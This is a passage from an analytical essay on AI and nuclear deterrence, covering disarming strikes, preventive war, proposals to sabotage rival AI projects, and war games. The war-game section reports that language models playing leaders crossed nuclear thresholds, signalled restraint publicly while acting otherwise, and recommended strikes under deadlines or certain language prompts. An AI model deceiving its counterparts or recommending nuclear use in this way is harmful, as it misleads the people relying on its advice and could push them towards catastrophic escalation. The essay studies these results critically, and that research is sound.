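| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a state's 100 launchers would almost certainly face retaliation. At 99 per cent, which would be a remarkable achievement, retaliation would still be more likely than not. A 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 would require the chance of failure against each launcher to be only about one in 1,000.

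In practice, the failures would not be independent. A new kind of camouflage could fool the same software everywhere, and one broken data link could spoil every strike. Suppose that nine times out of ten the system destroys each launcher with 99.9 per cent probability, but one time in ten a common flaw cuts this to 51 per cent. On average, the system still destroys 95 per cent of the launchers and leaves five. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 81 per cent, and there is a one-in-ten chance that about 49 survive.

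Shared failures therefore make a disarming strike look more attractive on paper, but they also make its failure far worse. The attacker also has to know how likely the common flaw is, and it cannot test its system against the rival's real forces in wartime conditions to find out. The Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time would have reported a much higher accuracy rate to its operators.

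A good missile defence could stop retaliation by a few surviving mobile launchers, but it would be of little use if the attacker missed one fully loaded submarine. If five launchers survived with one warhead each and no decoys, the present American system could fire eight of its 44 interceptors at each warhead. On paper, it would stop all five about 99 per cent of the time. But a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and 44 interceptors would leave at least 156 of those unopposed.

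Scholars disagree about how many surviving nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says that most academics think even a few would be, because no political aim is worth losing several cities. On this view, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons instead of 80 per cent would achieve nothing. Others, including many American officials, favour damage limitation. They think losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more credible.

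Nuclear states have mostly behaved as though one surviving weapon would not be enough to deter an attack. Press notes that nearly all of them have sought an assured ability to retaliate, and that China, long the exception, has moved in the same direction. This caution makes sense for a defender, whose rival may be desperate or badly informed. But it does not show that an attacker would accept losing one city, and no government has tested this.

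### What a frightened state might do

A state may act as if it were vulnerable even when it is not, because its leaders have more to lose by underestimating a rival's AI than by overestimating it. Press observes that even people who doubt that AI can find hidden weapons concede that it will reduce confidence that those weapons would survive an attack.

The simplest response is to build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 200 cuts the chance of losing them all from 37 to 13 per cent. Cutting the force to 50 would raise it to about 61 per cent, so Lieber and Press warn that further arms reductions could be dangerous while conventional weapons and sensors keep improving. But a rival that sees the new launchers may conclude that it needs more weapons to target them.

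A state can also disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. This makes its forces harder to destroy, but in a crisis it looks much like preparation for an attack. A rival that believes it could still destroy the weapons in their garrisons may feel pressure to strike before they leave. Winter-Levy points out that crews who drive faster or communicate less are also more likely to have accidents.

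A state can adopt launch on warning without building new missiles, and the policy works even if a rival knows where every silo and launcher is. But it is also the policy under which a false alarm is most likely to cause a war. Horowitz similarly expects insecure states to accept riskier automation. An AI system that could never find more than half of a state's launchers might still do great harm if it led that state to adopt launch on warning.

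How much time states have to adapt depends on the kind of AI advance they face. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible for years before they were ready. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build what it needed. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless that lead grew, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because governments may guard AI secrets more closely and better AI will speed up further research.

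A breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy thinks the United States might learn to find launchers in data it already collects without China knowing. China would have no specific reason to respond, and the United States might have a real, if temporary, advantage. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on it. The president would have to believe that the AI had located every weapon and identified every decoy, with no way to check beforehand.

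### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

The state that is behind in AI might also launch a preventive attack before its rival's lead grows. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 how what scholars call a commitment problem can cause such wars even when both sides know a peaceful deal would leave them better off. The deal requires the rising state to keep a promise after it has become strong enough to break it.

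In a simplified version, two states dispute something worth *N* today and *L* over all later years. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, take everything if it won, and pay a cost of *K*. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to *q*, and the rising state will leave it only about that share of *L*. The most the rising state can hand over today is *N*. The declining state therefore does better by attacking if:

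*p*(*N* + *L*) − *K* > *N* + *qL*

Let *N* be 10, *L* be 90, *p* be 0.6, *q* be 0.2 and *K* be 20. Attacking is worth 60 − 20 = 40, and waiting is worth at most 10 + 18 = 28, so the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer an equal split to war, because each would get 50, while war gives the declining state 40 and the rising state 40 minus its own war costs. But the rising state could go back on the agreement once it was stronger. If *q* were more than a third, the declining state would do better to wait.

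AI might cause an unusually large and rapid fall from *p* to *q*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it to dominate others. Such a promise would be hard to make credible because a government can't easily prove that it has no other copy of a computer program.

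Nuclear weapons greatly change the calculation, because a state that loses the AI race but can still retaliate keeps some bargaining power over the things it cares about most, so *q* does not fall as far. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner cannot dominate the loser if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that states have reason to turn to high-risk strategies if AGI threatens deterrence.

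The leading state can retaliate too, which raises *K*. If a preventive attack in the example carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, with a loss of 1,000, its value would drop from 40 to −10. Waiting would then be better even if *q* were zero. A government would attack only if it thought the chance of retaliation was tiny, or if it considered domination by its rival nearly as bad as nuclear war. Winter-Levy thinks leaders are unlikely to consider domination that bad, because they know what a nuclear war would look like and have only a vague idea of life after losing an AI race.

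The historical record gives him some support. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Ludvik writes that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but that none of those crises ended in an attack. But there are few such cases, and no government in them believed it was about to lose its independence permanently to a rival's technology.

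### Deterring AI dominance by sabotage

A state lagging in AI could damage its rival's AI program, a less drastic step than war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a deterrence proposal on this idea. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the proposal as a response to the danger that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could tempt states into a disarming preventive strike.

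Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state would have little reason to seek dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in the training of a model, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this threat to exist. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

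Powell's argument shows why sabotage is attractive. In the example without nuclear retaliation, suppose sabotage lowers the lagging state's payoff by 5 and keeps *q* at 0.5. The state's expected payoff from waiting is then up to 10 + 45 − 5 = 50, more than the 40 it could expect from war. But if the sabotage also had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that lowered the state's payoff by 300, the expected payoff would fall to 20, less than the 28 from doing nothing.

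Pimpale doubts that sabotage would work for long. It has to happen before the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI, and he expects direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that governments may also be unable to tell how close a rival is. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

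Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such critics in the same magazine. They argued that states do not need to see a rival's work perfectly, because spies and hackers can learn a lot about AI companies, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The reply is reasonable for a large project that takes many months and employs thousands of people. It is less convincing for the last stage, when AI systems may do most of the research and a few weeks could matter. A government that suspected it was running out of time might skip mild sabotage and go straight to dangerous forms.

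Threatening sabotage might be more useful in negotiations than carrying it out. Pimpale considers a treaty that limits satellites, interceptors or the computing power devoted to military research, but sees no reason for the leading country to sign if only the other side benefits. A credible threat to sabotage its data centres would give it a reason, because it could accept limits in exchange for their safety. Each side would then need a way to check that the other was keeping to the limits and refraining from sabotage.

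## What war games show about AI and escalation

Researchers can't watch a real leader decide whether to trust a technology meant to disarm a rival, so they ask people to play out the decision in war games. More recently, they have also put language models in the leader's role, and the results have led to alarming headlines. Much of the alarm comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

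### Giving people a way to disarm a rival

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a war game to test how people behave when they can attack a rival's nuclear command network. The weapon was a cyberattack, not AI, but Lalwani's question about AI that finds missile launchers also applies here: would leaders act on a promised capability they could not check beforehand? Over about two years, 580 people played in 115 teams at the US Naval War College, Stanford, Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere. About 71 per cent were American, more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

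Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was disputing a border region with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in the region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote one plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions. No opponent responded to the plans, so the researchers could compare all the teams directly.

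The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. They told other teams that Other State had such a weapon against them. In a third set, both sides had the weapon, and in a fourth, neither did. The descriptions of the two sides' weapons used almost the same words, and both warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

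| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, and 9 per cent of teams did in the second. Vulnerable teams did not rush to fire before they lost the ability to do so, although Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack suggests they would. Many of their players said this vulnerability made them more cautious because they doubted that their weapons would work.

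The teams with a cyber weapon worried the researchers more. In the second scenario, more than 80 per cent of them used it. About 30 per cent of the teams without one included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned some form of counterforce, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on the command network, often alongside air strikes or special forces. Players seem to have believed the description of their own cyber weapon but discounted the same description of the enemy's.

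These results rest on few cases. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent is roughly six teams. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon unrealistically strong on purpose, and admit it would work only against a highly centralised network with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely.

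Many vulnerable teams also gave lower commanders authority to launch, or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team planned to publicise "dead hand orders" as a deterrent. Nobody had suggested this to them, so it is some evidence for Horowitz's prediction that states which doubt their second-strike capability will take more risks with automation.

The players also restrained each other. One reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A language model playing a leader alone has no colleagues to overrule it.

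### The first games with language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* lists the five models they used, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

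The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

### Payne's simulated crises

Most of these early tests were too short for a player to build a reputation and then exploit it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up longer crises in which each side could learn from the other's actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

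On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint and attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions.

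He also built in accidents, giving any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the escalation looked deliberate to its opponent.

By Payne's count, Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because accidents escalated the lesser actions it had chosen.

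No model made a concession in 21 games, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence.

Nuclear threats did not work well either. After an action at the nuclear level, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the opponent stepped down only 25 per cent of the time. For actions that Payne counts as nuclear use, the paper gives this figure as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (four of 28 cases) in another.

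Deadlines changed who won. In nine of the games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns, while in the other 12 the scenario set a limit of between 12 and 20 turns. These are the results when different models played each other:

| Model | Won and lost without a deadline | Won and lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

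GPT-5.2 kept its promises of restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in every game. In one contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won after ordering a limited nuclear strike.

Luck probably does not explain the reversal. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have come in games with deadlines only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the model's country faced a nuclear attack or its government faced overthrow. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from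 that of the story. However, GPT-5.2 also won both its games in the scenario about a contest over minerals, where national survival was not at stake, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people rate as helpful and harmless. On this view, training made the model slow to escalate but did not rule escalation out, and the prospect of certain defeat was enough to make it escalate. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

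### What the 95 per cent figure counts

The widely quoted 95% figure from Payne's simulations does not mean that language models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", although Singer described it that way in AI Frontiers.

Payne's paper uses the 95 per cent figure for two different things. In the results, it is the share of games in which both sides made some kind of nuclear signal. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, uses the figure in this sense and adds that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common". Later in the paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* follows this second meaning and reports that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 matches. Payne's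 essay for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), also refers to tactical use in almost all games.

Both statements can be true, because 20 out of 21 games is 95 per cent either way. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. But the figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counted any action that scored 450 or more as use, and two of those actions are only threats to destroy cities. A game in which one side made such a threat but neither side fired would still count as nuclear use.

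Neither figure is a share of choices. Two models each chose an action on each of the 329 turns, for a total of 658 choices. Payne lists 28 choices that scored 450 or more and were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices.

Counting by game makes rare choices look common, because the two sides had an average of 31 chances per game to use nuclear weapons. In the second scenario of the human war games, each team made a single plan, and 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. If people had a 9 per cent chance of using them at each of 31 decisions, about 95 per cent of their games would include nuclear use too. The calculation assumes that each decision is independent, but in practice a team that refuses once will probably refuse again. Even so, it shows how much the headline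 figure depends on whether nuclear use is counted by game or by decision.

Singer also quotes a *New York Post* headline saying that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and calls it accurate. Payne's study cannot support that comparison because no people played his game.

### A calmer picture from multiple-choice questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* produced much lower numbers. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published it in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

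In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

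The answers often changed between runs, however, even though only the order of the options differed. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and the most likely to advise against escalating, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

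The models chose nuclear options much more often for some countries than for others. On average, these options made up 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was deciding, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The differences could reflect bias in the training data or a reasonable reading of each country's doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response had smaller effects, significantly increasing nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

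A model that was cautious in a crisis was not always cautious on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the others. Every model almost always answered that a country should not acquire nuclear weapons.

### Why the results look so different

The three studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

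| | Schneider and colleagues | Payne | *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A team of people | A model playing a leader | A model advising a country |
| Number of decisions | One plan per scenario | About 16 turns per game | One answer per prompt |
| How to win | No winner | Gain territory | No winner |
| Reported nuclear use | 9% of teams in the second scenario | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers |

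Payne's scoring rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. A concession would usually have given the opponent more territory. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect the score. The models never saw the numerical values assigned to the actions, though they could see who was gaining ground.

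That makes it less surprising that the models never conceded. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for them to escalate than to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either could be true, but any sensible player would rarely concede under these rules. In the benchmark, by contrast, a model lost nothing by advising against escalation.

Payne's instructions also encouraged escalation. In his scenarios, he warned the models that backing down would cause allies to defect or invite challenges around the world, and in one he told them that success required "decisive nuclear action". He also made one leader cautious but anxious about looking weak, and the other unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. A model that behaved erratically in the second role was partly doing what Payne had asked. The differences between models are more informative,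 because each model played both roles and kept much of its own style.

The results also depend on which answers models can choose. Payne's models could fire one tactical weapon at a military target, a much smaller step than the benchmark's single option of "use of nuclear force". The benchmark's short lists of answers could also make models look less cooperative than they were. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original questions had allowed them only to cooperate or refuse.

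GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results are a useful check on these findings. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. In Payne's simulation, it crossed the threshold in one of the six open-ended games Payne counts for it and in all eight games with deadlines.

GPT-5.2 also took part in a third test. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted the first nine rounds of a crisis and asked nine models to choose only the tenth and last move. The models' side had the only nuclear weapons, so the enemy could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and on which side was ahead. The same model can therefore look almost incapable of recommending a nuclear strike or almost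 certain to do so, depending on the test.

The model matters as well as the test, and models in Touchent's game behaved very differently. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs even when its side was certain to win.

Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero when the instructions were in Japanese. Touchent then kept the instructions in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 37 per cent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and in 93 per cent when told to reason in English. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English had therefore more than doubled its original launch rate. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but he could not inspect the training data.

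### What the tests say about advice to leaders

Singer objects that leaders are very unlikely to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or even to consult one. Payne agrees that nobody is handing over the launch codes, but replies that models are starting to support human strategists, so people should know how the models reason. The benchmark's researchers make the same argument, and what the American commanders told Congress about AI in their work gives it some support.

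But that argument justifies a different experiment from the one Payne ran. His models played leaders, and no person read their assessments or decided whether to accept them. The benchmark is closer to real advice because models must make a recommendation. However, they give only a single option and a short reason, whereas an officer could ask follow-up questions, and a military system would have its own instructions and documents.

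The benchmark's most useful result for real advice is that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one receives that recommendation. That officer might pass it on without knowing that the others had received milder advice. Running the question many times and showing leaders the full range of answers would reduce this problem, though they would still have to decide which answer was right.

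Payne's study provides more evidence on forecasting, which is what Peters wants models of Chinese leaders to do. Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were close about two-thirds of the time. But the models' forecasts were badly wrong when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold on the nineteenth. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had identified a mismatch between GPT-5.2's words and actions, but interpreted it as a sign of weakness. Leaders would come to trust a model that forecasts well in ordinary times, but it can still miss a decision to escalate.

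Deadlines also matter for safety testing. A model that looks restrained when it has plenty of time may behave differently when it has ten minutes, as it might after a nuclear alarm. Developers would need to test models with and without tight deadlines, and to vary the language, country and wording, each of which changed the answers of at least some models.

Leo Keay argues in a RUSI article that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then ran detailed scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides usually turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, not when their survival was at stake, and nuclear use mostly stayed limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than victories.

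Keay notes that human exercises led him to similar conclusions. He had already given the model insights from war games, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

All these tests would be more informative with a human comparison. The benchmark has no expert answers to its scenarios, so it can show that GLM recommends nuclear options more often than ERNIE, but not whether either does so too often. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes a human comparison by giving six models and a group of business students the same prompts and lists of actions in four geopolitical simulations. Nuclear researchers could do the same with military officers.

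The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Newer versions have already replaced the three models Payne tested, as he expected. Touchent and the benchmark's researchers tested some later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies have since released newer ones, and nobody appears to have published a test of the latest models in nuclear scenarios. The figures for particular models therefore describe older versions. The sensitivity to deadlines and wording may persist in newer models, since it has appeared in models from several companies, but researchers would have to repeat the tests to know.

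A more direct test would combine the human and machine games by rerunning Schneider's scenarios and randomly giving some teams a language model as an adviser. If those teams chose nuclear alert or nuclear attack more often than the others, that would be the first experimental evidence that a model's advice can move people towards nuclear war. The experiment would also show whether players who overrule a reckless colleague are as willing to overrule a machine.

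## Whether existing deterrence theory is enough

Before researchers give a team in a war game an AI adviser, they need a theory to predict the results. Some scholars think Cold War deterrence theory can still provide one, while others think AI invalidates its assumptions. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because defenders of the theory admit large exceptions and critics still rely on its vocabulary.

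### The case for the old ideas

During the Cold War, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. Zatsepina builds her article around his argument. Leaders planning a conventional war can hope to win with bearable losses, and they often misjudge their chances. Waltz thought nuclear weapons removed that hope, because leaders need only make "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". In 1988 he wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

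The absence of nuclear war so far fits Waltz's theory but does not prove it, and Zatsepina notes that secrecy may hide many close calls. Still, if a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, Waltz's reasoning does not require precise estimates of how many weapons AI could find. Zatsepina replies that automated analysis will muddle these easy calculations. This could most likely happen if leaders came to believe that the analysis had found every weapon.

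Iskander Rehman makes a more modest case in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He writes mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. He considers nuclear deterrence theory richer than any other body of strategic thought on problems such as mutual vulnerability and the control of escalation. He recommends, for example, the stability-instability paradox, which holds that two states whose nuclear weapons protect them from all-out war may feel freer to fight small wars.

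Rehman expects AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence but not erase it. States have always competed to hide their own weapons and find their rivals', and he thinks AI will make leads in that contest shorter and harder to recognise. But he wants strategists to use the old literature selectively. Cold War theorists assumed that governments tightly controlled their arsenals and could measure each other's, whereas private companies now lead the development of AI. He sees no adequate historical precedent for building these companies' products into nuclear command.

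### The case for a new theory

In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson sets out three conditions for deterrence. Both sides must be rational enough for threats to influence them. The opponent must believe that the defender has the means and the will to act. The opponent must also understand the threat and trust that complying will avert it.

Scholars commonly divide deterrence research into four waves. The fourth began after the Cold War and drew on psychology, criminology and the study of terrorism. Johnson calls for a fifth wave that treats machines as participants in deterrence, not just as equipment.

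His claim that existing theories "are not applicable" once machines take part is stronger than his own reasoning supports. He accepts that rational leaders could already misread each other or fight wars they expected to lose, and political scientists had criticised the assumption of rationality for decades before AI became an issue. If a theory was useful despite human error, the possibility of machine error is not enough to reject it, and its critics have to show that machines would change its predictions.

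### Deliberation and estimates

Deterrence theory depends less on human deliberation than its critics suppose. It assumes that leaders respond to danger and threats, but they can do so hastily or badly. Even language models partly behaved as the theory predicts in Payne's simulations. The few nuclear threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would act, and opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they expected it to hold back. These results are weak evidence, though, because the game's rules rewarded escalation.

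Existing deterrence theory offers much less insight into a leader who deliberates carefully over conclusions that software has already drawn. Zatsepina adds that reasoning more consistently from incomplete records could make decisions worse. Software cannot account for a crisis that governments have never disclosed, and its users may not realise that the record is incomplete.

AI does more to undermine the assumption that states can estimate each other's capabilities. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the result until they saw other intelligence. Rehman doubts that any comparable instrument will reveal when a rival has built a superintelligent AI.

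Scholars disagree on whether AI will make rivals' forces easier or harder to assess. *AI and the Future of Warfare* argues that AI reduces uncertainty, which makes counterforce more appealing. Rehman expects more uncertainty, because states will use AI to create decoys and false data. He thinks this could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but also make leaders less willing to strike first. Both accounts are plausible, but the main worry is a confident attacker in the first and a frightened defender in the second.

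The Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University described the second danger as early as 2018, in a report summarised by Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. They argued that AI could cause instability by weakening the credibility of a state's retaliation, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. A threatened state could attack or deceive its rival's sensors, but that would deepen the security dilemma. Chen and Zhu also argued that better reconnaissance could help where governments distrust each other, by giving leaders more credible information.

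### Signals

In a crisis, a state has to convince its rival both that it will fight if necessary and that it will stop if the rival backs down. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, the abstract of a seminar paper about India and Pakistan, argues that AI makes the second task harder. With better surveillance, a government can see its rival's capabilities but not its intentions. Suppose Pakistan moves its missile launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. With good surveillance, India would see a move it might otherwise have missed, and might conclude that Pakistan was preparing to fire.

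The same surveillance could also reassure India by showing that the launchers had returned or had never left. The argument therefore works only if AI reveals more frightening movements than calming ones, or if leaders give the frightening ones more weight. The abstract claims that greater awareness leads to deeper suspicion but offers no evidence.

People already disagree about how to read nuclear signals, even without AI. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, studied five crises between India and Pakistan and concluded that Cold War logic does not apply there. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, including George Perkovich, have treated much of what others took for nuclear signalling in South Asia as empty rhetoric. *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, disputes this reading.

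This disagreement matters for anyone who wants to build software to recognise nuclear threats, because developers would have to label past statements as real signals or noise. Specialists still disagree about those labels years later. The software would reproduce whichever interpretation its developers preferred, and its output might look more certain than the historical evidence warrants.

### What Russia means by deterrence

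Zatsepina's study tests the assumption that rivals share a concept of deterrence. She chose Russia because she considers its thinking a distinct and influential alternative to the Western version. She used discourse analysis, which looks at how people use language to make sense of events, to trace the ideas of deterrence behind Russian doctrine and official statements.

The Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* is usually translated as "strategic deterrence", but "restraining" or "holding back" is closer. In Western deterrence, a state threatens a response and waits. *Sderzhivanie* also includes acting first to limit what an opponent can do, in peacetime as well as in war. Russia formally introduced the concept in its 2010 military doctrine and added conventional precision weapons and information operations in 2014. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia seeks to keep opponents uncertain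 about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation.

Russian military thinkers also value "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that he chooses what Russia wants. A Western threat is meant to change the opponent's choice by adding a penalty, whereas reflexive control influences the reasoning behind the choice, so it requires a close understanding of how the opponent thinks.

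Western analysts have misread Russia by assuming that it reasons as they do. Some thought Russia planned to exploit a "yield gap" by using small nuclear weapons to which the United States had no matching response. Zatsepina cites Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found no such idea in Russian doctrine. In their account, Russian planners count on the United States being less willing to escalate because it has less at stake in a war near Russia's borders.

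She argues that AI could amplify these errors even if it works as designed. Suppose Russia disperses some mobile launchers to discourage NATO from entering a regional war. Western software, trained on the assumption that a state disperses nuclear forces when it expects to use them, reports preparations for an attack. NATO raises its alert level, and Russian software classifies the alert as confirmation that the original move was necessary. The software's speed leaves less time to notice the misunderstanding, its opacity hides the assumption that caused it, and officials may trust its output because it looks objective. Russia might also use reflexive control, deliberately feeding the Western software misleading signs.

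Zatsepina makes no empirical claims about how Russia has integrated AI into nuclear decisions, and her evidence on AI consists mostly of statements by Russians. In 2021, for example, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre recommended using AI to analyse the military and political situation for decisions about nuclear forces, while leaving the final decision to officials. Their recommendation is evidence of interest in AI, but it doesn't show whether Russia has put such a system in place.

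The study is therefore convincing about language and doctrine but much less so about AI. Human analysts made the mistake about the yield gap without software. A program trained on Russian texts might even have corrected it by showing that the idea does not appear in those texts. Zatsepina needs a reason to expect software to repeat its makers' assumptions more often than it contradicts them.

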